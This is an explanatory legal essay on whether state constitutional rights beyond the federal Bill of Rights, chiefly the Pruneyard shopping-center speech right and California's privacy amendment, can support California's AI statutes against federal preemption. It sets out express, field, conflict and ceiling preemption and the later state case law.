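# State constitutional rights beyond the federal minimum, and whether they support state AI rules against federal preemption

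## Federal minimums, state powers and preemption

Each US state has its own constitution and list of rights, and the state's highest court is the final authority on what those rights mean. Some state courts have found rights there that the federal Constitution does not contain. In the best-known example, the California Supreme Court held in 1979 that, under the state constitution, people may speak and collect signatures in a privately owned shopping center. In *Pruneyard Shopping Center v. Robins* (1980), the US Supreme Court let that ruling stand, even though the First Amendment gave the speakers no such right.

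California has more recently passed some of the country's first laws on artificial intelligence. Congress has passed no general AI statute, but some in Washington want to stop states from writing their own rules. Defenders of the California laws can point to *Pruneyard* as a sign that a state may go further than the federal government. Whether that helps them depends on two bodies of law, one about constitutions and one about statutes, which are easy to confuse partly because people talk about a federal "floor" in both.

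### The Bill of Rights as a minimum

The Bill of Rights, the first ten amendments to the federal Constitution, limits what government may do to people. For example, government may not punish them for their opinions, search them unreasonably, or take their property without paying for it. The amendments originally bound only the federal government, but the Supreme Court later applied most of them to the states through the Fourteenth Amendment of 1868.

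A state usually violates these limits by doing too much to someone, and only rarely by doing too little. If the Fourth Amendment allows police to search a car in some situation, a state can still forbid its own officers to do it, because the driver loses nothing and nobody else has a federal right to have the car searched. Lawyers therefore call the federal guarantee a floor, meaning the minimum protection every state must provide. Above that minimum, protection varies from state to state.

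When a state gives one private person a right against another, it may infringe the other person's federal rights. If protesters gain a right to enter a shopping center, for example, its owner loses some of the right to exclude others from the property. The owner may then object under the federal Constitution that the state has taken property without compensation or forced a private business to host someone else's message. A state can therefore add rights only if they do not take away someone else's federal rights.

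Most federal constitutional rights also apply only against government. Courts call this the state action requirement, where "state" means government at any level. It can produce harsh results. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), county social workers had returned a small boy to his violent father, who later beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the boy had no constitutional claim against the county, because the father had done the harm. Courts make some exceptions, as in *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), which applied the First Amendment to a company that owned and ran an entire town. But that exception does not cover ordinary shopping centers, and in most states their owners can remove leafleters. By the same reasoning, an AI company that closes a user's account does not violate the First Amendment.

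The state action requirement limits only the reach of the federal Constitution, so it does not protect a company from state law. States have ample power to regulate private businesses directly. Congress can legislate only where the Constitution grants it a power, such as the power over interstate commerce, but states need no such grant. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer written for Congress, the Supreme Court uses the term "police power" for the states' general power of governing, which includes laws for public health, safety and welfare. States use this power to set speed limits, adopt building codes and enact most criminal law.

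California therefore needs neither permission from a federal statute nor a right in its own constitution to regulate chatbots. Where Congress has not legislated on the subject, the main federal limits on such a law are the individual rights in the federal Constitution and the dormant Commerce Clause, a limit that courts infer on state laws that discriminate against interstate commerce or unduly burden it.

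### When the Supreme Court may review a state court

When a state court recognizes a right beyond the federal minimum, someone has to decide whether its ruling rests on the state constitution or on a misreading of the federal one. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Michigan v. Long* (1983).

Two deputies in rural Michigan saw David Long's car swerve off the road. Long seemed to be under the influence of something, and there was a hunting knife on the floor of the car. The deputies searched the passenger compartment for other weapons and found marijuana, then found about 75 pounds more in the trunk. The Michigan Supreme Court threw out the evidence. Its opinion cited the Michigan Constitution twice but otherwise relied entirely on federal law, chiefly *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), which lets officers pat down a person they reasonably suspect of being armed. When the state appealed, Long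 argued that the US Supreme Court could not hear the case because Michigan's own constitution supported the result.

Long was invoking the doctrine of independent state grounds. As the U.S. Supreme Court later stated it in *Harris v. Reed* (1989), the Court will not consider a federal issue on direct review if the state court's judgment rests on a state-law ground that is "independent" of the federal claim and "adequate" to support the decision. The rule respects state courts and keeps the justices from issuing advisory opinions, which federal courts do not give. If the state court would reach the same judgment after the justices corrected its view of federal law, their opinion would change nothing.

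In *Michigan v. Long*, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for the majority that when a state decision seems to rest mainly on federal law, or to be interwoven with it, and its independence is not clear from the opinion, the Court will assume that the state court thought federal law required the result. A state court can avoid this assumption with a "plain statement" that it cites federal cases only for guidance. The Michigan court's two passing citations to the state constitution did not amount to one, so the Court took the case and held the search of the passenger compartment reasonable.

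Justice John Paul Stevens dissented because the Court had always presumed the opposite. He compared the case to a Finnish court freeing a Finnish citizen after misreading the US Constitution. Americans would have no grounds to complain, he argued, and the Court should be no more concerned when Michigan gives one of its own citizens extra protection.

The disagreement concerned only how to treat ambiguous opinions. The majority accepted that state courts must be "free and unfettered" in interpreting their own constitutions, and that it cannot review a ruling that clearly rests on state law. *Long* therefore mostly requires state courts to say clearly when they rely on state law. A court that fails to do so can often reach the same result when the case comes back, this time saying that it relies on the state constitution.

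This protection has a limit that matters a good deal for AI. An independent state ground settles what the state constitution means, but not whether the resulting right is compatible with federal law. If a company argues that a California right, correctly read, violates the company's First Amendment rights or conflicts with an act of Congress, the state ground cannot decide the case by itself, and the US Supreme Court may decide the federal question. Stevens's Finland comparison worked because nobody in *Long* had lost a federal right, whereas a developer that challenges a state AI law will claim that it has lost one.

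### Express, field and conflict preemption

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes valid federal law supreme over state law, including state constitutions. Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law, and courts recognize three main forms.

Express preemption occurs when Congress says in a statute that it displaces state law. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for instance, bars states from enforcing laws related to airline prices, routes or services. In 1992 the Supreme Court relied on that clause to stop state attorneys general from applying their consumer-protection guidelines to airline fare advertisements.

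Field preemption needs no such clause. Courts infer it when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that Congress must have meant to leave the states no room. Nuclear safety is the standard example. A state may not write its own radiation-safety rules for reactors, even if they are stricter than the federal ones. But whether a state law falls within the field can depend on the state's reason for passing it. In 1983 the Supreme Court allowed California to halt new nuclear plants until there was a proven way to dispose of their waste, because it accepted that the state was worried about cost and not safety.

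Courts also infer conflict preemption, which covers state laws that clash with a particular federal law, including when a person cannot obey both. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court can find compliance impossible even when a company could avoid the conflict by taking its product off the market. An AI developer with contradictory federal and state duties would therefore not lose its preemption argument merely because it could stop serving California.

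More often the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to do. Arizona, for example, made it a crime for unauthorized immigrants to work, whereas Congress had chosen to penalize their employers. A person could obey both laws by not working, but in *Arizona v. United States* (2012) the Supreme Court struck down the Arizona provision as "an obstacle to the regulatory system Congress chose."

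The federal immigration statute also contained a clause that expressly preempted state penalties on employers. That clause did not cover Arizona's penalties on workers, but the Supreme Court still held them preempted. The Congressional Research Service warns that an express preemption clause does not rule out implied preemption of state laws outside its terms.

Justice Clarence Thomas has called the Court's approach to obstacle preemption inconsistent with the Constitution, because it lets judges strike down state laws based on general purposes that appear nowhere in the federal text. Courts also sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' police powers. But obstacle preemption remains good law, and opponents of a state AI rule can invoke it when the federal statute is vague.

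### Two different floors

Federal law can also preempt state law in only one direction. Floor preemption displaces weaker state law but leaves stronger state law in place. Under the federal minimum wage, for example, a state may require employers to pay more but may not let them pay less.

Ceiling preemption also displaces stronger state laws. The Federal Meat Inspection Act bars states from imposing requirements on slaughterhouses "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. California passed a law that required slaughterhouses to immediately and humanely kill any animal that could not walk, and forbade them to sell its meat. Federal rules allowed some of those animals to go to slaughter after inspection. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), a unanimous Supreme Court held that the federal act preempted California's law as applied to slaughterhouses, because the law's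 extra protections were requirements "in addition to" the federal ones.

Federal law can set a ceiling on state protections without providing any of its own. In 2025 the original version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget law, included a ten-year ban on state enforcement of laws regulating AI models and systems. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, objects that the ban would have blocked state laws whether or not they conflicted with federal law, without providing any substitute oversight.

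Congress can make exceptions to a ceiling with a savings clause, which lists the state laws a statute leaves in force. How much the clause saves depends heavily on its exact words, according to a one-page guide from Duke University (2022). A clause that saves "generally applicable law," meaning law that applies to everyone, such as fraud or negligence law, would protect a lawsuit over a defective chatbot much better than it would protect a statute written specifically for chatbots.

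The word "floor" causes confusion because it is used for two different questions. A state may usually protect more than the federal Constitution requires, unless the extra protection takes a federal right from someone else. Whether a state may regulate more than a federal statute does depends on what Congress enacted in that statute. In the slaughterhouse case, California's power to go beyond the Bill of Rights was not in dispute, and the state lost because of a federal statute.

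In *Pruneyard*, the shopping center's owner argued that California's rule violated his federal constitutional rights. No one claimed that an act of Congress displaced the rule. The case is therefore direct authority that a state can protect rights beyond the federal Bill of Rights, but using it against a federal AI statute takes a further argument.

### The California laws

Three California laws come up repeatedly in this dispute. All are ordinary statutes passed under the police power, and none depends on a right in the state constitution. All took effect on January 1, 2026, though some provisions of SB 53 start later. SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents and respect whistleblower protections. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines frontier models as general-purpose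 models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, and Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging it as compelled speech. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), a district judge refused to block the law in March, and the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 but had not ruled by November 28. SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the user is talking to a machine and to maintain protocols for suicide and self-harm. Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026) explains that SB 1119, signed on September 10, 2026, will replace SB 243's provisions on minors with stricter ones, most of which start on July 1, 2027.

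## What the courts decided in Pruneyard

### The students' table

The PruneYard is a shopping center in Campbell, California, near San Jose. In the 1970s it covered about 21 acres and had some 65 shops, 10 restaurants and a cinema. Its owner, Fred Sahadi, banned leafleting and signature gathering unrelated to the center's business, and the center enforced the ban equally.

A group of high school students set up a card table in the central courtyard of the Pruneyard shopping center. They handed out pamphlets and asked shoppers to sign petitions to the president and Congress opposing a United Nations resolution against Zionism and attacking Syria's emigration policy. They were orderly, and no shopper seems to have objected. Security guards told them that they were breaking the center's rules and had to leave, and suggested that they move to the public sidewalk at the edge of the property. The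 students left at once and later sued for the right to return.

The students lost in the trial court. The judge found that Santa Clara County had plenty of other places to collect signatures, such as parks, colleges and post offices, and that the students had tried none of them. The state's Court of Appeal affirmed.

### Why the First Amendment did not help

A few years earlier, the students might have had a federal claim. In *Food Employees v. Logan Valley Plaza* (1968), the US Supreme Court protected union members who had picketed a nonunion supermarket in a Pennsylvania mall. It called the mall the "functional equivalent" of the business district in *Marsh v. Alabama*, the company-town case. Justice Hugo Black, who had written *Marsh*, dissented, pointing out that the mall had no homes, sewage plant or post office.

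Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court retreated in *Lloyd Corp. v. Tanner* (1972). The case arose at the Lloyd Center, a 50-acre mall in Portland, Oregon, where five young people had handed out invitations to a meeting against the draft and the Vietnam War. Guards threatened them with arrest, and they moved to the sidewalk outside. Two lower courts ruled for them, but the Supreme Court reversed, five to four.

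In *Lloyd Corp. v. Tanner*, Justice Lewis Powell wrote that the First Amendment restrains government, not a private owner who treats all speakers alike, and that inviting the public to shop does not turn a mall into public property. He distinguished *Logan Valley*, where the pickets were protesting a store inside the mall and had no other reasonable way to reach its customers. The handbills in *Lloyd* had nothing to do with the Portland mall where they were handed out, and public sidewalks ran all around it.

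Powell also wrote that it would be "an unwarranted infringement of property rights" to make the owner allow the speech when the speakers had other adequate ways to communicate. That sentence caused most of the difficulty in California because it could be read in two ways. It could mean only that the First Amendment did not override the owner's ordinary rights under trespass law, or it could mean that the owner had a federal constitutional right to keep the speakers out, which no state could take away.

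*Hudgens v. NLRB* (1976) ended the authority of *Logan Valley*. Striking warehouse workers had picketed their employer's shoe store inside a mall near Atlanta. Justice Potter Stewart, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, reasoned that if a mall were like a town, its owner could not choose among speakers by subject, because a town cannot. The Vietnam protesters had no First Amendment right to enter the Lloyd Center, so the strikers had none to enter this mall. He concluded that the constitutional guarantee of free expression had "no part to play" in such a case. He added that statutes or common law might still protect speakers against private owners, and the Court sent the case back to the National Labor Relations Board to decide under the federal labor statute alone.

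### The California Supreme Court finds a state right

Before *Pruneyard*, the California Supreme Court had already reversed itself once on whether people could hand out leaflets and collect signatures at a mall in San Bernardino County. In *Diamond v. Bland* (1970), it ruled for the speakers, relying partly on federal law. The same dispute came back after *Lloyd*, and in 1974 the court ruled 4–3 for the owner. The majority explained in a footnote that the state constitution could not help the speakers even if it was broader than the First Amendment, because a state may not use its own constitution to defeat someone's federal rights.

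In *Robins v. Pruneyard Shopping Center* (1979), the California Supreme Court voted 4–3 to overrule that decision. Justice Frank Newman's majority opinion relied on two provisions of the state constitution. Article I, section 2 says that everyone "may freely speak, write and publish" opinions on any subject and that a law "may not restrain or abridge liberty of speech or press." Section 3 gives people the right to petition the government.

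The First Amendment restricts Congress, whereas the first half of section 2 gives every person a freedom and does not mention government. Newman gave that difference little weight. He noted that the framers could have copied the federal wording and chose not to, but otherwise relied on earlier California decisions, which had protected pickets outside a bakery in a shopping center and antiwar leafleters in Los Angeles's privately owned Union Station. Some of those decisions cited federal cases that the US Supreme Court had since moved away from, but Newman thought the California decisions were still good evidence of what "liberty of speech" meant in California.

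He also relied on where people in the suburbs shopped. In one 30-day period, 685,000 of the 788,000 adults in the San Jose area visited at least one of its 15 largest shopping centers. The downtown business district had less than 5 percent of the county's retail sales. Californians must collect many signatures before they can pass a law or recall an official by popular vote, and the shoppers who might sign had moved to private land.

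Newman read *Lloyd* as a decision about how much the First Amendment protects speakers, not about mall owners' federal property rights. On his reading, Powell discussed property only to explain why a mall owner is not the government. Newman found support in *Hudgens* and in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), in which the US Supreme Court had used the labor statute to protect employees who wanted to distribute a union newsletter on their employer's premises. If a statute could require an owner to allow leaflets, he reasoned, *Lloyd* had not given owners a property right immune from regulation. States already restricted land use through zoning and environmental laws, and Newman thought free speech was at least as good a reason to do so.

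The new right had limits from the start. Owners could set reasonable rules on the time, place and manner of speech. Newman also quoted an earlier dissent in which Justice Stanley Mosk stressed that the case did not concern a homeowner or "the proprietor of a modest retail establishment."

Justice Frank Richardson, writing for the three dissenters, thought *Lloyd* was a property case because Powell's opening paragraph said the Court took it to consider whether the lower courts had violated the owner's property rights. He stressed that the students, like the Portland protesters, had other places to express their views. He also thought *Eastex* was irrelevant, because employees are already entitled to be at their workplace. He argued that an owner has the same federal rights in California as in Oregon, and that the Supremacy Clause forbids a state court to reduce them by reinterpreting its own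 constitution.

The majority and the dissenters agreed that a state constitution must give way to a federal right, and differed only on whether *Lloyd* had recognized one.

### The owner's claims in the US Supreme Court

Sahadi appealed. The US Supreme Court could hear the case even though the students' right came from state law, because the California court had rejected his federal claims when it recognized the right. For jurisdictional purposes, the justices followed the Court's long-standing practice of treating a state constitutional provision as a "statute," like any ordinary state law.

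In *Pruneyard Shopping Center v. Robins* (1980), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to affirm. Justice William Rehnquist, who had been in the *Lloyd* majority, wrote the opinion.

Sahadi argued first that *Lloyd* barred a state from requiring a mall owner to admit speakers who had other adequate ways to communicate. Rehnquist replied that *Lloyd* did not itself limit a state's police power or its "sovereign right" to protect broader liberties in its own constitution than the federal one does. Oregon had no law giving strangers a right to use private property, so the Court in *Lloyd* did not have to decide whether a state could create one.

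This passage makes *Pruneyard* attractive to defenders of state power, but Rehnquist added that a state may restrict private property only if it does not take the property without paying for it or "contravene any other federal constitutional provision." He also mentioned the police power and the state constitution together, and his reasoning does not seem to depend on which of them California had used, so an ordinary statute opening malls to petitioners would probably have been upheld too.

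#### Taking property

A regulation that goes too far can count as a taking, for which the Fifth Amendment requires compensation. The usual test comes from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which the Court upheld a landmarks law that had blocked an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. Judges look at the character of the government's action, its economic impact, and how far it interferes with reasonable investment-backed expectations. Rehnquist applied these factors in *Pruneyard*, though he took them from *Kaiser Aetna v. United States* (1979) and cited *Penn Central* only in a footnote.

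Rehnquist conceded that the right to exclude others is "one of the essential sticks in the bundle of property rights," and that California had "literally" taken that right to the extent that it let the students in. But government can damage a property right without taking property in the constitutional sense. He found nothing to suggest that letting people petition there would make the PruneYard less valuable or harder to run as a shopping center. It covered several city blocks and was open to the public, and Sahadi could set rules to keep speakers from disrupting business. The students had behaved well and kept to the common areas. In those circumstances, the fact that they had "physically invaded" the property did not settle whether there had been a taking.

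In *Kaiser Aetna* the Court had found that the federal government went too far when it demanded free public access to a private pond. The owners had spent heavily to dredge the pond and build a marina for members, whose fees paid partly for privacy. Sahadi had made no comparable investment in privacy, since his business depended on attracting the public.

The ruling depends a good deal on Sahadi's evidence. Rehnquist wrote that the owners had "failed to demonstrate" that the right to exclude was essential to the use or value of the center. An owner with evidence of lost sales would presumably have had a stronger case.

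Rehnquist gave Sahadi's due process argument much less attention. A state law that regulates property satisfies due process if it is not arbitrary and has a real connection to a legitimate aim, and he accepted promoting free speech as a legitimate aim. California did not have to show that the students had nowhere else to speak, and it could decide for itself that access to malls was necessary to protect the speech rights it had recognized.

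#### Compelled speech

Sahadi's last argument was that the state was making him use his property as a forum for other people's speech. He relied mainly on *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), which protected a New Hampshire driver who had covered the state motto, "Live Free or Die," on his license plate.

Rehnquist thought the cases quite different. New Hampshire had made a man display the state's own message on the car he used every day. California had prescribed no message, so there was no danger of the state favoring one view over another. Shoppers were unlikely to mistake the students' opinions for the owner's because the center was open to the public, and Sahadi could put up signs disclaiming any connection with the speakers. California malls now often post notices about solicitors. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *PruneYard Shopping Center v. Robins* has a photograph of one at a Walmart in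 Mountain View that asked customers not to give solicitors money.

Sahadi also cited *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974), in which the Court struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from political candidates they had criticized. Rehnquist briefly distinguished that case. The Florida law penalized newspapers for what they had published and might have led editors to avoid controversy, and he found that neither concern applied to a shopping center.

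These distinctions help a state only when its law resembles a requirement to allow access to a courtyard. California's training-data law, AB 2013, does not choose a developer's opinions, but it does specify a subject on which the developer must speak. Rehnquist's point that California had dictated no message is therefore of limited use in defending AB 2013.

### The concurring justices

Justice Thurgood Marshall joined the whole opinion but still believed that *Logan Valley* was right and that the First Amendment itself should protect speakers in malls. He praised the California court for joining "a very healthy trend" of reading state constitutions more generously than the Supreme Court read the federal one. In his view, Sahadi was claiming that a state could never revise its law of trespass. He thought accepting that claim would bring back the era of *Lochner v. New York* (1905), when the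 Court protected common-law rights against reform.

But Marshall thought the Constitution limited how states could define property. He wrote that it protects a "core" of common-law rights, including rights against trespass, which government may not abolish without a compelling need or a reasonable substitute. California's rule did not come near that core, because it applied only to places already open to the public and let owners impose reasonable restrictions.

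Powell, who had written *Lloyd*, agreed with the result but refused to join the part of Rehnquist's opinion on compelled speech. Justice Byron White joined his separate opinion. Powell thought Rehnquist had made too much of the center being open to the public, since a person who invites customers in has not agreed to host political campaigns. If a state opened the bulletin board of a small shop or the lobby of an office building to anyone, people might well assume that the owner agreed with what they read there. The owner would then have to accept the mistake or speak up to correct it, so being free to post a disclaimer would not help an owner who preferred to say nothing.

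Powell also gave examples in which the owner would have a grievance even if nobody mistook the speakers' views for the owner's, such as a minority-owned business facing leafleters from the Ku Klux Klan. In Powell's view, Sahadi lost because he had shown nothing of the kind and had not even said that he disagreed with the students. Powell warned that the decision was not "a blanket approval" for turning private commercial property into public forums.

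White added that the Constitution did not require any state to follow California. He also doubted that a state could make a mall provide a convenient place for every political, religious or social group to argue and raise money. He and Powell objected to Rehnquist's reasoning on compelled speech, which the other seven justices supported. The justices agreed on property, except that Justice Harry Blackmun declined to join one sentence, which said that the federal government, unlike the states, generally has no leftover authority to define property in the first place.

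### What the Court did not decide

The U.S. Supreme Court held that a state constitution may require a large shopping center open to the public to admit people who want to speak and collect signatures, subject to reasonable rules. On the facts of the case, this did not violate the owner's property rights or First Amendment rights. The Court did not hold that federal law gives speakers such a right, and it did not approve similar rules for small shops or homes.

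The Court also did not rule on preemption, since Sahadi relied on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments and not on any act of Congress. The United States filed a brief against him, urging the justices to affirm. The California opinion mentioned federal labor law, but only as an example of a statute that can make an owner tolerate speech. Rehnquist listed only constitutional limits on a state's power over private property because Sahadi had raised no others, so his omission of federal statutes is not evidence that a state right would survive a conflicting one.

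### Other states and later California cases

*Pruneyard* left each state to decide whether its own constitution protects speech in privately owned shopping centers, and most states that have decided have found that it does not. Four other state supreme courts have recognized some version of the right and kept at least part of it: Washington's in *Alderwood Associates v. Washington Environmental Council* (1981), Massachusetts's in *Batchelder v. Allied Stores* (1983), Colorado's in *Bock v. Westminster Mall* (1991) and New Jersey's in *New Jersey Coalition Against War in the Middle East v. J.M.B. Realty* (1994).

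Most of these states' protections are weaker than California's. The Massachusetts court protected people collecting signatures to get candidates on the ballot. Washington's court later limited its rule to collecting signatures for ballot initiatives. The Colorado court relied partly on the city's own involvement in the mall. New Jersey's protection comes closest to California's, since it covers political leafleting at large regional malls. Oregon's court protected signature gatherers at the Lloyd Center itself in 1993, then disavowed that ruling in 2000.

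At least a dozen state high courts have refused to follow California, including those of New York, Connecticut, Michigan, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin, Ohio and Minnesota. Their usual reason is that their free speech clauses, like the First Amendment, restrain only government. New York's highest court read its clause this way in *SHAD Alliance v. Smith Haven Mall* (1985), even though California's drafters had borrowed their clause from New York and the wording is almost the same. Mall owners with property in several states therefore face different rules. *Knowing When (or Whether) to Say When* (Huben and Gholian, 2014), a survey of the law for the industry, describes the result in some states as "a challenging balancing act."

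California's Supreme Court has since moved some way toward the majority. In *Golden Gateway Center v. Golden Gateway Tenants Association* (2001), a tenants' group wanted to distribute its newsletter inside a San Francisco apartment complex against the landlord's wishes. A year earlier, according to the Daily Journal's *Free speech at the shopping mall*, the court had called the state's speech clause "broader" and "greater" than the First Amendment. Justice Janice Rogers Brown, writing for a plurality, acknowledged that in 1979 the court had "departed from the First Amendment jurisprudence" of the US Supreme Court. She kept the 1979 ruling but concluded that California's clause, like the First Amendment, requires state action. Private property can satisfy that requirement only if the owner opens it freely to the public, as a mall does, and the apartment complex did not qualify.

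Brown's reading took away much of the advantage that section 2's wording seemed to offer. If the clause applied to private conduct generally, a user might invoke it against an AI company that censored or excluded him. Under Brown's reading, he would first have to persuade a court that the company's service is the equivalent of a public square.

Later California decisions have both upheld and limited the right. In *Fashion Valley Mall v. NLRB* (2007), a majority of the California Supreme Court held that malls may not ban speakers who urge shoppers to boycott their stores. But in *Ralphs Grocery Co. v. United Food and Commercial Workers Union Local 8* (2012), the court held that the private walkway outside a supermarket's entrance is not a public forum under the state constitution. To qualify, an area must invite people to linger and talk, as the PruneYard's courtyard does. The picketers in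 *Ralphs* still won because two California labor statutes protected them. Law Journal Newsletters' *Case Notes* (2015) reports that a state appeals court later took the same view of store entrances, upholding an outdoor center's right to keep people from soliciting donations there.

The 1979 right is still California law within those limits. The 1980 decision that let it stand is also still good federal law, though opponents tried in 2025–26 to have it overruled.

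## Other California rights that go further than the Bill of Rights

*Pruneyard* became famous because the mall's owner had federal rights to assert and took the case to the US Supreme Court. Most California decisions that go beyond the Bill of Rights never reach that court, because they restrain only the government. The state's criminal cases are the clearest examples. In 1955, the California Supreme Court let defendants exclude evidence that police had seized illegally from someone else, which the US Supreme Court has never required.

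### Searches and article I, section 24

The fullest defense of the practice is in the California Supreme Court's *People v. Brisendine* (1975). In June 1970, two sheriff's deputies looking for fire code violations in the San Bernardino National Forest found four men camping near an illegal campfire. The offense called only for a citation, but the deputies had left their citation books in the car, nearly two hours away over rough ground in the dark. Before setting out, they searched the campers' gear. One deputy opened a frosted plastic bottle and two envelopes from Michael Brisendine's knapsack and found marijuana and illegal pills.

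Justice Stanley Mosk, writing for a 4–3 majority, held that the deputies could pat the men down because they had to walk out with strangers who might be armed. They could also look inside the knapsack, because it was too stiff for them to feel what it held. But they had no reason to think that a bottle the size of a pill container held a weapon. Opening it violated the state constitution's ban on unreasonable searches, so the trial court should have excluded the drugs.

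The prosecution might well have won under federal law. In *United States v. Robinson* (1973), the US Supreme Court held that police may fully search anyone they lawfully take into custody, whether or not they have reason to expect a weapon. Mosk declined to follow *Robinson* and relied only on the state constitution, although its search clause is almost identical to the Fourth Amendment. He argued that the similarity proved little, because the first state constitutions protected these rights before the federal Bill of Rights existed. Justice Louis Burke replied in dissent that clauses with nearly the same wording should have the same meaning. He quoted a delegate to California's 1849 convention who said the clause came "word for word" from the federal Constitution. Mosk's history fits Massachusetts better than California, but the court has the power to interpret the state clause differently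 even if it was copied from the federal one.

Mosk had a practical reason to say explicitly that he was relying on state law. The US Supreme Court had recently sent back a California case about a search of household trash because it could not tell which constitution the state court had relied on. In *People v. Krivda* (1973), the California Supreme Court certified that it had relied on both and kept the same result. The plain-statement rule in *Michigan v. Long* later made such exchanges largely unnecessary.

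Mosk also pointed to article I, section 24, which voters had added to the state constitution in November 1974. It provides that California's rights "are not dependent on those guaranteed by the United States Constitution." He noted that, according to the official ballot pamphlet, this only reaffirmed existing law. Section 24 therefore confirmed a power that the court already had. Other state courts exercise the same power, including Hawaii's high court, which had rejected *Robinson* under its own constitution in 1974. Section 24 concerns only the relationship between the two constitutions and does not mention acts of Congress.

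### The voters push back

California's constitution is unusually easy to amend. An initiative needs signatures equal to 8 percent of the votes in the last election for governor to get on the ballot, and a simple majority to pass. Voters have used this power to undo court rulings. In February 1972 the California Supreme Court held that the death penalty violated the state's ban on "cruel or unusual" punishment. Voters amended the constitution to restore the death penalty that November.

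Proposition 8 of 1982, which its backers called the Victims' Bill of Rights, weakened the state's search cases by forbidding courts, with some exceptions, to exclude relevant evidence from criminal trials. In *In re Lance W.* (1985), the California Supreme Court concluded that judges could now exclude illegally seized evidence only when the federal Constitution required it. Proposition 8 did not change what counts as an unreasonable search. If deputies opened Brisendine's bottle today, they might still violate the state constitution, but he could no longer use that violation to keep the marijuana out of his trial.

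Proposition 115 of 1990 would have amended section 24 to forbid California courts from giving criminal defendants greater rights than the federal Constitution does. The affected rights included privacy and protection from unreasonable searches and cruel punishment.

The California Supreme Court struck down that part of the measure in *Raven v. Deukmejian* (1990). Voters may amend the constitution by initiative, but only the legislature or a constitutional convention may propose a revision, meaning a change to the basic plan of government, for voters to approve. Proposition 115 changed only a few lines of text, but Chief Justice Malcolm Lucas reasoned that it would have given the US Supreme Court the final say on a whole class of California rights. Proposition 8 had removed one remedy and left state judges in charge of the rest. Lucas, whom Governor George Deukmejian had appointed, did not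 favor broad rights for defendants.

The court in *Raven* left the rest of Proposition 115 in effect. California voters can therefore still overturn a particular state right by initiative, but they cannot use an initiative to tie all of a defendant's state rights to federal law.

### The 1972 privacy amendment

Voters have also added rights. In the same election that restored the death penalty, they approved Proposition 11, which added "and privacy" to the list of inalienable rights in article I, section 1. The federal Constitution does not mention privacy. Proposition 11 did not define the word or specify who had to respect the right, so courts have relied heavily on the arguments printed in the ballot pamphlet.

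Assemblyman Kenneth Cory and Senator George Moscone wrote the argument in favor of the amendment. They worried that computers would make it possible to build "cradle-to-grave" profiles of every American. They told voters that a new file opened whenever someone applied for a credit card, bought life insurance or interviewed for a job, and that people often could not see or correct these files. They promised that the amendment would stop government and business from stockpiling unnecessary information and from using information collected for one purpose to serve another.

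Senator James Whetmore, who wrote the argument against the amendment, replied that the law already restrained such practices and that lenders and insurers needed the information. He did not dispute that the amendment would apply to lenders and insurers. Ozer's history *Golden State Sword* (2025) describes the amendment as an allocation of power. According to Ozer, legislators and voters feared that government and corporations with new technology would leave individuals with little chance of protecting themselves.

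#### Undercover police at UCLA

The courts first applied the amendment to the police. A professor sued as a taxpayer to stop the Los Angeles police from paying undercover officers to pose as students at UCLA and keep files on what people said in class. In *White v. Davis* (1975), the California Supreme Court unanimously let his suit go forward.

The justices identified four practices that the amendment aimed to stop: gathering personal information secretly, collecting or keeping more than necessary, using it for a new purpose, and keeping records without a reasonable check on their accuracy. They also held that people could sue under the amendment without waiting for the legislature to pass a law, and that the government needed a compelling interest to justify an intrusion. The police had not yet answered the complaint, so the court did not decide whether they had broken the law.

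#### Drug tests at Stanford

The leading decision on private organizations is the California Supreme Court's *Hill v. National Collegiate Athletic Assn* (1994). The NCAA, a private association of more than 1,000 colleges, required athletes in championship events and football bowl games to consent to drug tests. An official watched them urinate, and anyone who refused testing could not compete. Stanford athletes sued, the university joined them, and two lower courts ruled the testing unconstitutional.

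The California Supreme Court reversed, but it first held that the privacy right binds private parties. Lucas, again writing for the majority, noted that the ballot arguments had repeatedly referred to business, and wrote that exempting business now would be an electoral "bait and switch." The NCAA objected that other state rights, such as those on searches and due process, apply only to government. Lucas answered that each clause has its own wording and history, and he confined the holding to privacy. The later *Golden Gateway* decision, which required state action under California's speech clause, therefore did not affect the privacy right. So a person whose data an AI company has taken can at least sue under the privacy clause.

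*Hill* also made such suits hard to win. A plaintiff must show a legally protected privacy interest, a reasonable expectation of privacy in the circumstances, and an invasion serious enough to be "an egregious breach of the social norms." The interest may be in personal information or in the freedom to make intimate decisions and act unobserved.

A defendant can defeat any of these elements or argue that its conduct serves a legitimate competing interest. The plaintiff may reply that a less intrusive method would have worked, and the court weighs the two sides. Lucas kept the compelling-interest test for obvious invasions of interests fundamental to personal autonomy, such as forced sterilization. He read *White* as a case about government threats to free expression.

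When weighing the interests, a court may also be more lenient with a private organization than with the government, because people can usually take their business elsewhere and a private group is free to choose its members and terms. Lucas added that the balance might shift if an organization controlled access to something vital.

The athletes lost on this test. They were used to medical examinations and shared locker rooms, knew about the testing in advance, and had signed consent forms. Lucas accepted that watching someone urinate was intrusive enough to require a justification, but found that fair competition and the athletes' health justified it. He treated their consent as voluntary even though refusing meant they could not play, because nobody has a legal right to play college sports. An online company could make a similar argument about users who click to accept its terms of service.

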